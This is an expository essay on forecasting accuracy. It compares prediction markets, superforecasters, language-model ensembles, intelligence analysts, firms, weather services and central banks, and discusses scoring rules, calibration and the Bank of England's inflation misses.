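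Mild extremizing is still a reasonable general policy. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for one common way of averaging, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters know different amounts.

### How a market combines forecasts

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people who think the event has a 70% chance should buy at any price below 70 cents. On an exchange such as Kalshi, they buy from someone who disagrees. If few people are trading, there may be nobody to buy from, and the price becomes outdated.

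Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a way around this problem. A program called an automated market maker always offers to trade, and a sponsor covers its losses. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which companies including Microsoft had adopted by then. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, the program computes

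C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the change in C that the trade causes. The price of a Yes share is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and no shares have been sold, so the price is 50% and C is 69.3. A trader buys 50 Yes shares. C rises to 97.4, so the trader pays $28.1, or about 56 cents a share, and the price moves to 62%. If the event happens, the shares pay $50 and the trader gains $21.9. A second trader, who thinks the chance is 80%, can buy about 89 more shares for $63.5 before the price reaches 80%. That trader gains $25.1 if the event happens and loses $63.5 if it does not.

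A trader's profit is b times the natural logarithm of the new price of the outcome that occurred divided by its old price. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so traders who care only about average profit and trade once do best by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.30 here, however many people take part. With b at 1,000, the first trader's 50 shares would have moved the price only to 51%, and the sponsor could have lost up to $693.

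The price after the second trade is the second trader's probability. It reflects what the first trader knew only if the second considered the earlier price before trading. A market price is therefore not an average, so the identity for averages does not apply to it. On an ordinary exchange, people with more money and more confidence have more influence, and those who keep losing tend to run out of money. This mechanism depends on some traders being better than others.

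### How accurate public markets have been

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared markets with poll-based models during the last month of the 2024 US election, using trading records supplied by Kalshi. The table shows average daily Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| | National race | 56 state and district contracts | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
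|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.046 | 0.108 | none |

The national column covers a single event, so it is less decisive than it looks. Polymarket's price for Donald Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models stood at 50% or 51%, and Trump won. If he had lost, a steady 59.5% would have scored 0.354 and a steady 50% would have scored 0.25, reversing the ranking. Kalshi also beat both models in the seven battleground states, but these add little independent evidence because Trump won them all. The Senate races were more varied, and Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight in them was only 0.004.

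Crane and Strumpf's study of Kalshi's election traders is more informative about who sets the price. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Critics had argued that such a group would set prices that reflected its own politics. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. Those who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. Crane and Strumpf conclude that a market can be accurate with an unrepresentative crowd, as long as profit-seeking traders can bet enough to set the price. This supports the combination view against the objection that crowds must be diverse, but it undermines the idea that members are interchangeable, because Kalshi's price depended mostly on a few very active traders.

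A different measure reverses the ranking of the platforms. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle, in which PredictIt was right 93% of the time, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%. This measures only whether the market leaned the right way, and the platforms did not list the same contests, so a platform with easier questions would look more accurate. When Crane and Strumpf compared the markets on the same days of the national race, PredictIt was less accurate than the others, with a score of 0.219.

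Economic data provide more separate events for testing forecasts. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, compared the prediction market Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. On the day of release, the average of Kalshi's implied distribution missed headline inflation by a mean of 0.069 percentage points, against 0.081 for the survey. Both missed core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, by 0.070. The survey was slightly closer on unemployment, missing by 0.109 against Kalshi's 0.117. Only the gain on headline inflation was statistically significant, and only on some measures. About five months ahead, Kalshi predicted the Fed's interest rate about as well as the New York Fed's survey of market professionals.

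The outcome that Kalshi's traders rated most likely was also correct on the day of every Fed meeting since 2022, a record that futures prices did not match. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference to one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders put more weight than futures traders on the half-point cut that the Fed made. They also warn that few people trade the contracts on extreme outcomes, and that prices may include a premium from traders insuring themselves against bad news. The survey and the market both combine many informed opinions, so the combination view predicts their near tie.

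Good Judgment claims a clearer win over a market. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by the company's data scientist Karvetski, compares its superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts of a rise, a hold or a cut, the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, where lower is better. When each meeting counted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are far from independent, so the effective sample is closer to 25 than to 1,756. The direction of the result agrees with the ACE results, in which who was in the crowd mattered more than whether it used a poll or a market.

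### Thin markets, shared errors and weak members

The House column in the election table shows how a market can fail. Kalshi opened its 24 district contracts six days before the vote, and together they drew $236,000, against about $10 million for the Senate races. FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate, and a trader who followed it would have earned 58 cents on each dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf blame the small sums, which gave informed traders little reason to correct the prices, but they concede that the sample is too small to rule out chance. They similarly attribute PredictIt's weaker score in the national race to its limit of $850 per trader on each contract.

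Averaging also does little when everyone makes the same mistake. The three poll-based models in the national race all stood at 50% or 51%. By the identity, combining them would have improved on their average score by less than 0.0001. Suppose all forecasters have the same typical squared error, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The squared error of an average of n forecasts is then r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single forecast. If r is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the squared error to 55% of a single forecast's, and averaging a hundred cuts it only to 50.5%. Some shared error is unavoidable, because part of any event is unpredictable to everyone.

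A weak forecaster can make the average worse than the best forecaster alone. If the weaker of two forecasters has k times the squared error of the better one, and their errors have correlation r, their plain average has (1 + k + 2r√k)/4 times the better one's squared error. When the errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the weaker forecaster's squared error is less than three times the better one's. That limit falls to about 1.7 times at r = 0.5 and about 1.2 times at r = 0.8. Colleagues who share sources and training tend to make similar errors, so they have to be nearly equal in skill for averaging to beat relying on the better one.

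*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a contest to rank 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best single evaluator, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the actual one. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45, and the combined judgment of 346 managers reached 0.19. Adding the best investor to Gemini lowered the correlation to 0.67. Combining Gemini with a model that had scored 0.71 alone raised it to 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Every larger combination did worse than Gemini alone.

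This comparison favors the single evaluator because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results, while anyone choosing beforehand would have had to guess. In a second round with 26 new projects, the correlation between the models' old and new standings was about 0.54, so an earlier winner would have been a good but uncertain choice. The managers' crowd was also better than its ranking suggests. Its five top picks raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's picks raised 50%.

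Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker language models could together match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 model configurations, which they sorted into 16 groups so that the models in each group had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

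| Way of combining a pair | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both their own members |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 66% |
| Weights learned from past forecasts | 28% | 96% |

With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Peng and colleagues searched an average of 70 pairs per group and picked the winner using the same questions they scored. The 28% figure is a better guide to what someone choosing a pair blindly could expect. Larger teams added little. Teams of three succeeded in 12 groups, and teams of four or five succeeded in 11.

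The learned weights did much better than the plain average, but few organizations keep the records needed to learn them. Peng and colleagues fitted each pair's weights on about half of the questions in its group, which came to at least 500 resolved questions that both members had answered. They split the questions at random instead of by date, so the study does not test whether weights learned in one year still work in the next.

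## The case that accuracy comes from how an organization works

Peng and colleagues could learn weights for their pairs of models only because ForecastBench keeps a scored record of every forecast. Keeping such a record is a working routine, like asking a colleague to check a draft. The organizational view holds that routines like these produce accuracy, and would do so with almost any competent staff.

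The argument starts from the mistakes an analyst may make when working alone, such as misreading a source, forgetting how often similar events happen, or judging an event 60% likely one week and 75% the next on the same evidence. A manager who questions the draft will catch some of these mistakes. Colleagues bring facts the analyst lacked, an agreed scale helps people mean similar things by "likely", and people can see from their past results where they tend to err. The ACE experiments support this argument. Training and teamwork together cut volunteers' error scores by 28%, mostly by making forecasts less noisy. But those volunteers worked in their spare time on a website. The most detailed evidence from people who forecast for a living comes from a small Canadian intelligence unit.

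### A unit that checked its own forecasts

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior officials across the Canadian government. The behavioral scientist David Mandel described Barnes's rules in a 2014 article for the magazine Policy Options. Barnes had analysts express uncertainty with a fixed set of terms, each tied to a number, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. They recorded the number in the internal version of each report, while outside readers saw only the words. Barnes later checked whether the forecast events had happened, which intelligence organizations rarely do because it takes so much time.

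Several people shaped each forecast. One analyst wrote it, normally consulting other experts and officials, and the analyst's manager reviewed it. The manager also made the final decision on whether a sentence counted as a forecast or as an explanation of something that had already happened.

Mandel and Barnes went through the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and found 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the analysts gave numerical probabilities for 1,943 of those. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened in each case. As a check, both examined the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%. After excluding forecasts whose outcomes remained unclear and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts.

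The Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, splits as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error)

Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240, and the analysts' error was about 69% lower. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by uncertainty), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they seldom gave forecasts near the middle of the scale, which are of little use to a decision-maker.

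The exclusions do not explain the result. When Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts with unclear outcomes, scoring them as partly right or partly wrong, the Brier score rose to 0.090. Treating every "could" and "might" as a 50% forecast gave a score of 0.097.

When one event that happened and one that did not were picked at random, senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years in the secretariat, gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with about 91% for junior analysts. Analysts may learn from years of review, which would favor the organizational view, but weaker analysts may also leave before they become senior.

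### Caution, and a way to correct it

The analysts' main fault was caution. On harder questions, their typical forecast was 10.6 percentage points closer to 50% than their record justified, compared with 4.4 points on easier ones. The gap was also larger on questions that mattered more to policymakers, at 7.1 points compared with 4.4. People are usually overconfident about hard questions, so Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts differ because they are under pressure. They have to defend their assessments to managers and skeptical officials, and a mistake on an important question hurts them most. If that is right, the same scrutiny that helps analysts tell likely events from unlikely ones also makes their forecasts too cautious.

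An editor can correct underconfident forecasts after analysts make them. Mandel and Barnes applied the usual extremizing formula, which pushes probabilities toward 0% or 100%, and found that it fitted best with the parameter *a* set to 2.2. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But the formula produces numbers such as 92%, which aren't on the division's nine-point scale, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each adjusted forecast to the nearest point on the scale. That left a gap of 4.6 points.

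| Analyst's probability | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After remapping | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The remapping has a serious drawback at the ends of the scale. The division once forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and the rule would change that forecast from 10% to 0%. In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) observe that the Brier score penalizes underprediction and overprediction equally, while the public is much harder on an analyst who missed a war than on one who warned of a war that never came.

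The gain is also smaller than the drop from 12.7 to 4.6 suggests. Calibration error contributed only 0.016 to the Brier score, so removing nearly all of it would lower the score from 0.074 to about 0.06. Mandel and Barnes fitted the rule to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. They add that regular readers may already have learned to take the division's words as stronger than they sound, in which case those readers would correct the adjusted forecasts a second time.

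### Why numbers and not words

Nobody could have found or corrected the analysts' caution without knowing what they meant by their words. Vague wording can also mislead its readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

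The US and British intelligence services now define their probability words as numerical ranges. In a table by the analyst Jeremy Levin in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), "likely" covers 60% to 79%. If the event happens, a forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16 and a forecast of 79% has one of 0.04. Someone who sees only "likely", including anyone trying to score the forecast years later, can't tell what probability the forecaster had in mind.

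In a larger Canadian follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extracted 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. They could translate the wording of 2,013 forecasts into probabilities, but the other 1,609, or 44%, were too imprecise to score. The forecasts they could score again had very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident.

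If analysts who wrote only words were also accurate, then writing down a number probably did not make Barnes's analysts accurate. The numbers did let the division measure its accuracy, and they would also help readers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about ten years of this research and find the same accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts assigned numbers. But accuracy fell substantially when they scored the forecasts by what readers would take the words to mean. Much of the skill that analysts put into a report can therefore be lost before a minister uses it.

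Analysts have reasons for preferring words to numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts found it hard to calculate a number for events they knew only partly about, and feared that numbers would mislead. Levin similarly argues that a shop can estimate from thousands of visits how many customers will stop at a display, but an analyst predicting one person's decision has few past cases and relies mainly on knowledge of that person's character and situation. Levin proposes that analysts map their arguments and state how certain their reasoning makes them, separately from the probability they give readers.

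The Canadian results answer part of this objection. The division's analysts made the kind of judgments Levin describes, about particular governments and armed groups, and events they rated more probable did happen more often. A probability can be useful without coming from a table of past cases, as long as someone checks it against the outcome. Levin's argument is stronger against false precision. A nine-point scale is already about as fine as many analysts would accept, and these results do not show that a finer scale would be better.

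The dispute is old. In a June 1973 memorandum that appears in a history published by the CIA, the US official Andrew Marshall called the existing ways of expressing uncertainty "unsatisfactory", and in 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numeric probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in US intelligence still resist scoring forecasts and prefer to evaluate analysis through critical review. A reviewer can see whether an analyst used sources properly, but finding out that a whole office is too cautious requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

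### Whether the questions were easy

Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the Canadian analysts' score is comparable with other people's. The analysts looked less than six months ahead in 59% of their forecasts and less than a year ahead in 96%, while the experts in Tetlock's earlier research often looked five or more years ahead. The analysts scored 0 or 0.01 on over half of their forecasts, meaning they chose 0%, 10%, 90% or 100% and were right. Experts also rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when hindsight can make an outcome look obvious, so a question labelled "harder" may not have been hard. Tetlock and Mellers add that their own best teams had similar Brier scores over similar periods.

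Analysts also influenced what they forecast, because they had no set list of questions that a rival also had to answer. Their wording can affect the scores too. The division forecast that war was "very unlikely", at 10%, and that distrust was "almost certain", at 90%, to prevent an alliance between a country and an armed group. Both forecasts imply that things will probably stay as they are, so the division's discrimination score is vulnerable to the problem with mixed wording that Merkle and Hartman identified. The high uncertainty figure of 0.240 therefore doesn't prove that the questions were hard.

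Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, answers the charge that analysts picked easy subjects by noting that managers usually assign or help shape analysts' topics, whereas traders in a prediction market choose what to bet on. Analysts also work to a policymaker's deadline and, unlike ACE forecasters, may get no chance to update their forecasts.

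The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy questions had produced the good results. The reports' key judgments, which analysts place at the start because they matter most, were as accurate as the rest. If easy questions had produced the good results, near-certain forecasts (5% or less, or 95% or more) should also have been the best, but they discriminated less well than the more doubtful ones and were no better calibrated. Even if analysts had said 50% for all 1,609 vague forecasts, the whole set would still have clearly beaten several kinds of guesswork.

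These checks make it unlikely that the analysts built their record on trivial questions. They don't show how much better the analysts did than an informed outsider would, because guesswork is easy to beat. Mandel's article discusses an American comparison of finished reports with a market inside the intelligence community, which was inconclusive. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to a market and to analysts who work in the conventional way, and varying one feature at a time.

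The Canadian studies are even weaker evidence of what caused the accuracy. They include no similar unit that skipped the manager's review, so the division may have done well simply because it hired well. A Dutch study by Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide, in the same journal issue as Levin, is slightly better evidence. The researchers rated assessments that trainees in the Netherlands Armed Forces had written to qualify as analysts. Trainees whose work followed professional standards more rigorously made more successful predictions, although the link between rigor and precise probabilities was weaker. Assessments that settled on "50–50" tended to be less rigorous. But abler trainees may be both more rigorous and more accurate, and the study cannot separate the effect of rigor from that of ability.

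### Well-managed firms

*Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20,000 firms, using a survey that the UK's Office for National Statistics sent out in July 2017 and November 2020. Twelve questions covered management practices, such as how many performance indicators a firm tracks, whether it sets targets and who knows about them, and whether bonuses and promotions depend on performance. Each answer scored between 0, for the least structured practice, and 1, for the most structured. A firm's management score is the average of its answers, and the mean across firms was 0.554.

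The same survey asked firms to forecast their own sales and the growth of the UK economy. The error is the gap, in percentage points, between forecast growth and actual growth. Bloom and colleagues compared a firm at the 90th percentile of the management score with one at the 10th. The last row of the table uses their estimates that control for industry, location, size, age, ownership and managers' education. The sales estimate also controls for how much the firm's sales had varied in the past.

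| | Sales forecast | GDP forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 17.4 points | 5.94 points |
| Reduction at the better-managed firm | 3.46 points (20%) | 0.28 points (4.7%) |
| Reduction after allowing for other differences | about 4.3 points (25%) | about 0.14 points (2.3%) |

The link with sales forecasts is substantial and has a plausible explanation. A firm that reviews its orders and costs every month will notice a downturn sooner than one that waits for the annual accounts. But each firm forecast its own sales, which is easier for a business with steady customers. A firm that sets sales targets and works toward them may also partly make its forecast come true.

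The GDP forecasts avoid these problems because every firm in a given wave had to predict the same figures for the same economy. There the advantage of better management was small, and it may partly reflect optimism. Firms were on average too pessimistic about the economy, since one wave followed the Brexit vote and the other came during the Covid pandemic, and better-managed firms were more optimistic. In a year when growth fell short of everyone's forecasts, optimism would have made theirs worse. Better-managed firms may also pay more attention to published forecasts. In an earlier version by Bloom and colleagues (2021), based on about 8,000 firms and the first wave alone, their forecasts were closer to those of the professionals whom the Bank of England surveys. If so, any firm could adopt the useful routine at almost no cost.

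Better-managed firms also gave narrower ranges around their sales forecasts, as they should if they know they forecast well. The difference was about 15% of average uncertainty before Bloom and colleagues controlled for other firm characteristics, and about 3% afterwards.

None of this establishes that management causes accuracy, and Bloom and colleagues state that they cannot separate cause from effect. A talented chief executive might introduce performance reviews and also forecast well, without the reviews affecting the forecasts. A firm in a calm market has a more predictable future and also more time to improve its management. Controlling for education, productivity and past swings in sales reduces these worries but doesn't remove them, because a survey can't record everything that makes one firm's managers more capable than another's. The link also leaves most of the variation in sales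 forecast errors unexplained. To test causation, an experiment would have to improve management at randomly chosen firms and compare their later forecasts with those of the others.

### What star analysts lose when they move

Job changes give researchers another way to separate the effects of people from those of organizations. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda report that star security analysts who switched employers immediately performed worse, and that the decline lasted at least five years.

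The size of the loss depended on where analysts went and with whom. Those who moved to less capable firms, and those who moved without colleagues, lost the most. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms also declined, but only for two years. Those who joined a more capable firm, or brought team members with them, had no significant decline in the short or long run. Investors seem to have anticipated some of this, because a firm's share price reacted more negatively when it hired a star from a more capable competitor than when it hired from an equal or weaker one.

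Luck alone cannot easily explain this pattern. If stars declined only because firms had hired them after an unusually good year, those who moved to stronger firms or brought colleagues should have declined too. Selection remains a problem, since an analyst whose work is already slipping may have to settle for a weaker firm. Still, the results suggest that part of a star's performance depends on the employer's resources and on familiar colleagues, and that an organization can keep some of that performance by hiring a whole team.

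These results concern reputation more than forecasting accuracy. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda identified stars from the annual rankings in *Institutional Investor* magazine, which are based on votes by money managers. Voters may reward an analyst for prompt calls, clear reports and good access to company executives as well as for accurate forecasts. An analyst who moves to a smaller firm also loses the sales staff who put those reports in front of clients. The analyst's ranking could therefore fall even if the forecasts stayed just as accurate.

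In a 1999 study of company earnings forecasts, the accounting researcher Michael Clement found that analysts were more accurate when they had more experience and worked for larger employers, and less accurate when they covered more companies and industries. Clement treated an employer's size as a sign of the resources available to its analysts, such as data and support staff. But large employers may also have an advantage partly because they can afford to hire better analysts. To separate the effects of hiring and resources, researchers would have to track the same analysts' earnings forecasts as they moved between large and small employers, as Groysberg, Lee and Nanda did with rankings.

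## The case that accuracy depends on the subject: weather services and central banks

A firm in a calm market may forecast its sales well no matter who runs it. The fourth view applies the same reasoning to whole professions. Weather services and central banks both employ many specialists, run large computer models and publish forecasts on a fixed schedule. Weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades. In August 2021, by contrast, the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4.0% that winter, but it reached 10.8% a year later. On this view, the atmosphere is easier to predict than an economy, and better staff or routines could close little of the gap.

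The atmosphere follows physical laws that don't change, and a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. Inflation depends on how people and firms set prices and wages, which does change. A central bank that forecasts high inflation also raises interest rates to prevent it, and this response can make a good forecast wrong.

Weather forecasters also learn much sooner, and more often, than central banks whether they were right. A service that gives a chance of rain for 100 towns every day gets 36,500 results a year, although neighboring towns share much of their weather. The Bank of England publishes four forecasts a year, each reaching three years ahead. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) reviewed the forecasts from August 2021 onward, using 13 one-year errors and five three-year errors.

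### How weather forecasts improved

The US Weather Bureau began publishing the chance of rain nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American forecasters had become very well calibrated.

Routine probably explains much of this. *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) describes a Dutch experiment in which forecasters gave probabilities for a year, saw a summary of their results, and then made better forecasts in a second year. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, but forecasters at a weather service get both.

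In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about a day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather everywhere, which the forecasting center makes by combining millions of observations with its previous forecast. The computer then applies the equations of motion and heat in small time steps, and errors in the starting estimate grow as the steps accumulate. Satellites, better ways of using their data, finer grids and faster computers have extended the range of forecasts by reducing those errors or slowing their growth, which routine alone could not have done.

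These gains are in discrimination. Even a forecaster with a complete record of their past mistakes needs observations to know that a storm is forming over the Pacific.

Routine scoring helps a weather service decide which improvements to keep. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) agrees on a set of headline scores with the European governments that fund it and reports on them every year, according to its forecast evaluation. If a new version of the model scores worse than the old one on the same days, the staff find out within weeks. In ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director-general credits upgrades to the physics model with one of the largest recent gains in forecasts for the days ahead.

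Weather services have also begun to use AI models, which learn patterns from past weather instead of solving the physical equations. ECMWF (2025) put its own AI model into daily use alongside its physics model in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and said the AI model used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF (2025) added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, from which users can work out probabilities. If 36 of the 51 show rain, the unadjusted chance of rain is about 70%. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, credit ECMWF as the first weather service to offer such a set of AI forecasts, in June 2024. ECMWF replaced both AI models with second versions in May 2026, on the same day it upgraded the physics model.

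The AI models still depend on physics. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most of them train on an archive of past weather that ECMWF built by combining historical observations with its physics model. They also start each forecast from the physics system's estimate of current conditions. Developers outside ECMWF have trained rival models on the same archive, so part of the skill ECMWF accumulated over decades has passed to others as data.

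There is a limit to how far ahead even a very good weather service can forecast. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts it at about two weeks. In its simulations, cutting the errors in the starting estimate of the atmosphere by 90% extended useful forecasts by no more than five days, because even tiny errors eventually spread to the largest weather systems.

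### What the Federal Reserve knew

In at least one case, an institution has beaten its rivals at forecasting the economy. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared inflation forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve with those of commercial forecasters. The Fed keeps its staff forecasts secret for five years, so the commercial forecasters had not seen them. Romer and Romer found that anyone with access to both should have relied almost entirely on the Fed's forecast.

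The Fed has more economists than its rivals, but it also had the advantage of knowing its own plans, which has little to do with talent. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) cites research by Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang that attributes the Fed's forecasting lead to this knowledge. Commercial forecasters had to predict both the next economic shock and the Fed's response to it, while the Fed's staff had a much better idea of the response.

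The Fed's lead later shrank. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) extended the comparison to 1992–2001. In those years the Fed's staff still forecast inflation better than commercial forecasters, but only over a very short horizon, and they no longer forecast economic growth better. Both groups also lost much of their advantage over simple rules of thumb.

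One explanation is that the Fed became more open. In 1994 it began announcing its interest-rate decisions, which gave outsiders some of the knowledge behind its staff's advantage. But this does not explain why everyone's forecasts became less accurate relative to the rules of thumb. The American economy was unusually calm in the 1990s, and when inflation barely moves, a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The fourth view explains that part of the decline better than any explanation based on the Fed's staff.

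### The inflation miss of 2021–2023

The calm ended with the Covid pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and of Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of a large panel of outside economists.

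The table gives the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives extra weight to large misses.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Consensus Economics (UK) | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
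| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Every forecaster's error at least tripled between the first period and the last. The Bank of England ranked fourth of the six central banks in the surge, and Bernanke found little reason to single it out for criticism.

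The six central banks' relative accuracy also did not persist. Sweden's Riksbank was the most accurate in 2015–19 and the least accurate in the surge, while Norges Bank went from last place to second. If some central banks were much better at forecasting than others, the ranking should have changed less. This evidence is weak because there are only six banks and the energy shock hit Europe harder than Canada.

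The Bank's largest miss was its August 2021 forecast of inflation for the end of 2022, which was 8.2 percentage points too low. When staff reran the forecast with the energy prices that later occurred, the error shrank by about 4 points. The original forecast had taken future gas prices from the futures market, and by the summer of 2022 that path was 77% below the actual price. Higher world export prices accounted for almost 1 more point on the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff attributed a further 2 points to firms passing on those costs faster and more fully than usual.

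This breakdown is somewhat generous to the Bank. Staff ran the energy calculation on a model they had improved after the shock, and they estimated the extra 2 points when they already knew the outcome. The share attributed to energy is still persuasive, because traders with money at stake had also failed to foresee the rise in gas prices.

The errors that followed are harder to excuse. Two-year-ahead forecasts since August 2021 were too low by an average of almost 2 percentage points for inflation and almost 3 for wage growth. Surprises in energy prices and interest rates explain little of this. The Bank of England suggests that workers sought higher pay to make up for higher prices, which pushed prices up again, and that firms and workers may have made lasting changes to how they set prices and wages.

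### How far ahead the Bank could see

Coroneo compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with the rule of forecasting no change in inflation. The table shows the average size of the errors in percentage points, and the share of the rule's error that the Bank's forecasts removed.

| Horizon | Bank, 2014–18 | No change, 2014–18 | Share removed | Bank, 2019–23 | No change, 2019–23 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
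| Current quarter | 0.10 | 0.31 | 68% | 0.21 | 0.97 | 78% |
| One quarter | 0.29 | 0.59 | 51% | 0.61 | 1.67 | 63% |
| One year | 0.87 | 1.32 | 34% | 2.39 | 3.09 | 23% |
| Two years | 0.92 | 2.03 | 55% | 3.06 | 3.57 | 14% |
| Three years | 0.88 | 2.23 | 61% | 3.06 | 3.56 | 14% |

The Bank beat the rule at every horizon in both periods. For the later period, Coroneo's statistical tests confirm this lead at every horizon when they use absolute errors. The results are less clear when the tests use squared errors or penalize errors in one direction more heavily.

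In the later period the Bank's advantage shrank quickly beyond the next quarter, as one would expect if inflation is predictable only a short way ahead. In the calmer period its advantage was large again two and three years ahead, but this is probably weak evidence of foresight, because the Bank's longer forecasts stay close to its 2% target and so do well whenever inflation returns there.

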